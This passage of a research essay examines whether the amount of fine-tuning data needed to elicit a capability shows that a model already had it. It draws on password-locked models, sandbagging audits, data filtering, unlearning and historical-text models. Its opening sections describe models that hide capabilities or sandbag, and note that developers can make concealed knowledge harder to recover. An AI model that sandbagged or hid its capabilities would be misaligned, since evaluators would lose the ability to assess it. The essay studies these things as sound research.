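Premise 3* can fail when the examples are poor or the model never earns a reward, as the misses in the password experiments show. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reports that developers can also make hidden knowledge harder to recover, even for someone who trains the model further. A model can therefore have a capability and still need a lot of information to show it, at least when someone has worked to conceal it.

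How often a test misses a capability depends on the amount and quality of the fine-tuning data. Suppose the test counts a capability as present if fine-tuning brings the model close to its score with the password. With four good examples, it would detect the hidden skill on programming and maths, two of the four main tasks studied by Greenblatt and colleagues. With 512 examples, it would also detect the skill on MMLU. With critiques from the strong model, it would detect the skill on all four tasks, and with Llama-7B's solutions it might detect it on none.

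These counts aren't detection rates, because the four tasks aren't a sample of hidden capabilities in general. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a team tried to identify models that were concealing their abilities, says the same of its own results. The study used ten models and one team, and both kinds of concealing model came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of acquired goals or because they reason about their situation. Even if a method uncovered ten hidden capabilities out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

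#### Does the order of the pretraining data matter?

A capability might also be hard to elicit because of how the model stores it, even if nobody tried to hide it. The order of the pretraining data could affect how it is stored. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on two simple tasks, copying the first or the last symbol of a short string. The network had to infer which task to do from four solved examples. The balanced curriculum kept both tasks equally common throughout, while the imbalanced one began with 90 per cent of one task and moved gradually to half and half.

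All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to do both tasks on new strings, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced curriculum did. Bruijns and colleagues fine-tuned the networks that had learned both tasks to refuse one and continue doing the other. Those trained on the imbalanced curriculum mostly refused only the intended task, while those trained on the balanced curriculum often refused the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning.

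The networks had similar scores before fine-tuning, but they did the tasks differently. Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, with its average value. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 51.9 per cent on copying the first symbol and 42.9 per cent on copying the last. In the imbalanced networks, it fell to 2.06 per cent on the first but stayed at 99.1 per cent on the last. The balanced networks relied on the same component for both tasks, so training them to refuse one also affected the other.

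This is good evidence that two models with the same capabilities can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. It doesn't show that data order alone changes how much information fine-tuning needs. The refusal experiment measured how far the effect of fine-tuning spread to the wrong task, not how many examples it took to reach a target score. The curricula also appear to differ in how much of each task they contain, as well as in order. If a mixture changes at a constant rate from 90:10 to 50:50, one task makes up about 70 per cent of the training examples overall, compared with 50 per cent in the balanced curriculum.

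A schedule that moves from 90:10 to 10:90 would give each task the same total share as the balanced curriculum does. An experimenter could then fine-tune both kinds of network on a related task and compare their EDL at the same final score. If both kinds did equally well on the two copying tasks beforehand but one needed ten times as many bits, the extra bits would be due to how it stored the skills, not to a lack of them.

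## When a capability is known to be absent, is much information needed?

The password experiments used models that had the skill in question. Premise 3 is about models that lack the skill, which should need much more information to gain it. This is harder to test because no check can confirm that a skill is missing in the way a password can confirm that a hidden skill is still there. A low score isn't enough, because the skill may be latent. The best evidence of absence is the training data, since a model can't have a skill that nothing in its data could have taught it.

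Researchers can only establish that a capability is absent if they have the whole pretraining corpus, and even then they can miss traces of it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on English documents, but a few of them quoted a sentence or two of French. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2's developers could still get some basic French from it with a suitable prompt. Someone who had checked only the main language of each document would have counted French as absent.

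Another approach is to train only on text older than the skill. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when nobody was writing programs for digital computers. The paper calls such models "contamination-free by construction", but reports that talkie knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents, or old books with modern introductions, can let such knowledge in.

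Measuring the model's loss on later text is a useful but coarse check. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), talkie's base model needs 1.138 bits per byte to encode text from before its cutoff and 1.605 for text from after it, or 41 per cent more. This suggests that much later knowledge is missing, although changes in style could also raise the figure. The higher loss can't show that any particular fact is missing, since the same model contains information about the United Nations.

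### Leaving a subject out of the corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared several models whose training data had a hazardous area of biology removed with a model that trained on everything. All the models had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained on 550 billion tokens, about 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training.

The stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a long list. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the mid-training documents, including many harmless ones. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all models had the same number of training tokens. Filtering did not noticeably damage their general abilities.

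A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test for the removed subject by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models scored at about chance on it.

Next, they fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. When developers instead suppress knowledge after pretraining, a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer have usually restored it.

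Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression in models that had learned the subject, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. That text could hardly have taught either kind of model the subject, so the suppressed models must already have had the knowledge they recovered. As with the birthdays in the previous section, this is better evidence of earlier learning than speed alone.

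These results support Premise 3 for a subject that consists of many separate facts. They show how much text was too little, but they don't measure how many bits the filtered models needed. Scientific articles contain a lot that the test doesn't cover, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might work better.

The filtered models also had more of the capability than their scores suggested. They answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could read and use scientific text but lacked the facts.

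#### The same test with medicine

Rathi and Radford provide a closer comparison between hidden and absent knowledge, using medicine, a benign subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, they removed documents that a classifier had labelled as medical. For others, they filtered single tokens, which also covered a medical phrase in an article about farming. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

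For comparison, they took a model that had learned medicine and applied an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representation of medical text. They then fine-tuned every model on medical articles until its loss matched that of the untouched model. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this loss in the fewest steps, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the differences. The figures below are for the largest models.

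| What happened to medicine | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Learned, then suppressed by unlearning | 1 |
| Medical documents removed | 1.5 |
| Medical tokens readable but not trained on | 3 |
| Medical tokens replaced | 13 |

The unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped almost immediately, while theirs fell gradually. The starting loss was therefore a poor indicator of what the model had learned earlier.

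The order of the table follows how thoroughly each filter worked. After token replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. The loss from document filtering is still large, yet that model needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as the model that had learned medicine before the ability was suppressed. A researcher would have trouble telling these two models apart from the amount of data alone.

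Even the factor of 13 is useful mainly when the researcher has both kinds of model for the same task, because the number of tokens needed can easily differ by more than that between tasks. If an unfamiliar model needs 10 million tokens to learn law, the medical results don't show whether 10 million is a lot. The comparison also counts tokens, whereas Donoway and colleagues predict that an absent capability takes many bits to teach. Neither filtering study measured excess description length (EDL).

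### How much exposure is enough?

If small traces of a subject can matter, it helps to vary them deliberately. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with a corpus they generated. Each maths problem began as a graph of quantities and the operations connecting them. A template then turned the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the same calculation could appear in either setting. The researchers knew exactly which problems the model had seen.

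The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens. Problems in the common setting had 2 to 20 operations. Those in the rare setting had only two, and their share of the data varied between models. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems with up to 20 operations, half from each setting. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got every step and the answer right.

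Reinforcement learning didn't carry the skill over to the rare setting when that setting made up none of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, or only 0.1 per cent of them. When it made up 1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, the model learned to solve problems in the rare setting with as many as 20 operations. Under this procedure, then, a model that had seen 10 million tokens of the rare setting did no better than one that had seen none.

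The successful models' pretraining data contained no long problems in the rare setting. It contained long problems in the other setting and the basic vocabulary of the rare one, and reinforcement learning combined the two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining has to supply the elementary steps but doesn't have to include complex examples. This is direct evidence against inferring from the success of later training alone that a model learned the whole skill in pretraining.

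The failures at 0 and 0.1 per cent are harder to interpret, because those models may never have earned a reward. A few worked solutions might have been enough to teach them that problems about teachers in a school use the same arithmetic as problems about animals in a zoo. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they used reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning after pretraining.

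In a related experiment, pretraining included problems with at most 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved the models on problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost never solved before. Using part of the same computing budget for mid-training on the 11-to-14-operation problems beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Someone who saw only the reinforcement learning might credit pretraining with preparation that came from mid-training.

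### Are new facts different from new skills?

It is easier to ensure that a model lacks a fact, because an experimenter can invent one. The best-known result, however, used real facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions, half about facts it knew and half about facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts substantially more slowly. They took this as support for the view that models acquire knowledge mostly in pretraining.

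They sorted the facts by how the model answered, not by searching its training data, so some of the "unknown" facts may have been latent. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoids this problem by using invented people. Models that had learned about one group in pretraining were slow to learn about a new group in fine-tuning, and their knowledge of the first group deteriorated rapidly while they did. Mixing some of the old data with the new only partly prevented this deterioration. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also separates kinds of new knowledge, but it studies the resulting false answers rather than the speed of learning.

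A model can be slow to learn a fact that takes little information to specify. If all 365 days are equally likely, a stranger's birthday takes 8.5 bits to encode. A model that already gave the right day a probability of one half would need 1 bit. Learning the new fact may take many passes over the data, but Alice doesn't have to send anything more to repeat the data. Premise 3 is therefore false for a single new fact if "much more information" means thousands of bits.

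Premise 3 becomes true when there are many facts to learn. A thousand unrelated birthdays take about 8,500 bits to specify, whatever the training method. Premise 3 is therefore likely to hold for a specialist subject with thousands of separate facts.

EDL isn't suited to measuring this kind of learning. It would be about zero, as with memorised random labels, even if the model had learned every birthday in the training set. It could be negative, since *How do language models learn facts?* finds that models become overconfident in wrong answers while acquiring knowledge. To measure how well a model learned particular facts, an experimenter would have to ask the model about those same facts in different words.

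Unlike birthdays, examples of a skill share a rule, and a learner that finds the rule early needs little information to learn the rest. Slow learning of birthdays is therefore weak evidence that a new skill would also require a lot of information. The filtering experiments have the same limitation, because much of what they removed was factual.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest distinguishing knowledge from propensities such as toxic language. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models didn't consistently resist later fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude. If that is right, removing the obvious examples of a behaviour doesn't make it absent in the way that removing the only textbook on a subject does.

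### Looking for false alarms

The inference is wrong when a model that lacked a capability learns it from little information. The clearest test cases are tasks that no earlier training could have covered.

Programming is one such task for talkie. Levine and colleagues prompted a series of models trained on pre-1931 text with example Python functions, then asked them to write new ones. They also tested models with the same architecture that had trained on web pages, including code. Even with 100 attempts per problem, the historical models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained models. Each of their correct programs was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

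One success was a function that decodes a cipher. The prompt included the encoding function, which moves each letter five places forward, and the model reversed it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A function of 100 characters has roughly 10,000 possible one-character changes, so picking the right one takes about 13 bits. Because 100 random changes would rarely include it, Levine and colleagues reasonably suggest that the model understood something about inverse functions. Although the programming language was new to the model, books from before 1931 could have taught it that subtraction undoes addition.

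The developer ricdomolm went much further in *talkie-1930-coder*, fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of software engineering work. The fine-tuned model solved 4.48 per cent of 446 real programming problems. Its web-trained twin, with the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75 per cent. Results varied between runs by about 0.7 percentage points for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the small gap between them is uncertain.

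Here a model that had not previously been trained on code performed almost as well as one that had, but only after a large amount of fine-tuning. This is compatible with Premise 3 and with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that pretraining saves proportionally less data as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Comparing the two models after 100 fine-tuning examples would be more informative.

There is one report of success with much less data. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code*, a summary written by a language model, describes talkie fixing one bug in a Python library after fine-tuning on 250 samples. If true, this would be the most striking candidate for a false alarm, but the summary is weak evidence. It doesn't give the number of attempts or a result for the twin. The 250 samples may also still contain a lot of information. If each had 10,000 tokens for the model to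 predict, at half a bit per token, together they would contain 1.25 million bits.

#### An invented dialect of Python

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports an experiment with "Python 4", a made-up dialect in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The models learned about it in mid-training, from up to 200 million tokens. They were then fine-tuned for two passes over 256 or 1,024 examples, 90% of which were Python 4 solutions.

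The fine-tuning examples followed four of the dialect's rules, and the models used those four more often afterwards. Four other rules didn't appear in the examples, and the models used them less. The models had learned the dialect in mid-training, but the examples alone could have taught some of the four rules they followed. A rule that applies to every line, such as the double semicolon, appears many times in a single program.

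The decline of the other four rules also contrasts with the password experiments, where fine-tuning on maths often restored programming. Mid-training included these rules, but fine-tuning on programs without them may have taught the models to leave them out. A researcher who looked only at the final scores could wrongly conclude that the models lacked the capability.

#### Success without the missing knowledge

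Some apparent successes don't require the absent capability. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. This didn't require medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to detect words that had rarely appeared in its training data.

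O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents with deliberately false information about the subject they had filtered out. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores, but it often raised them. False statements shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions, which would raise scores without adding the knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

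#### How often does it happen?

Confirmed cases of a language model learning a missing capability from little data seem to be rare and to involve simple tasks. Models can learn random word labels, one-line programs and perhaps a made-up punctuation rule from fairly little data, even though earlier training can't have taught them those particular tasks. There is no comparably well-documented case of a model learning a complex skill from a handful of examples after researchers had shown from its training corpus that the model had none of the skill's important parts.

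But few experiments could have found one. Most of the filtering studies are about bodies of knowledge, and the synthetic study used reinforcement learning. Ricdomolm's comparison uses a suitable pair of models but too much fine-tuning data. Nobody seems to have taken two matched models, one with a broad skill and one without, and measured the bits each needs across many tasks of varying complexity.

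Such a study would need many tasks. Suppose researchers tested ten skills that their models verifiably lacked, and none of the models could learn its skill from 1,000 bits. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26 per cent. If 1,000 bits are enough for 90 per cent of models that have the skill, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 3.5, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of earlier learning to only 78 per cent. With 50 skills and no false alarms, the ratio would be at least 15, and the chance would rise to about 94 per cent. These figures would apply only to skills like those in the sample, so a study of medical facts alone would provide little evidence about programming.
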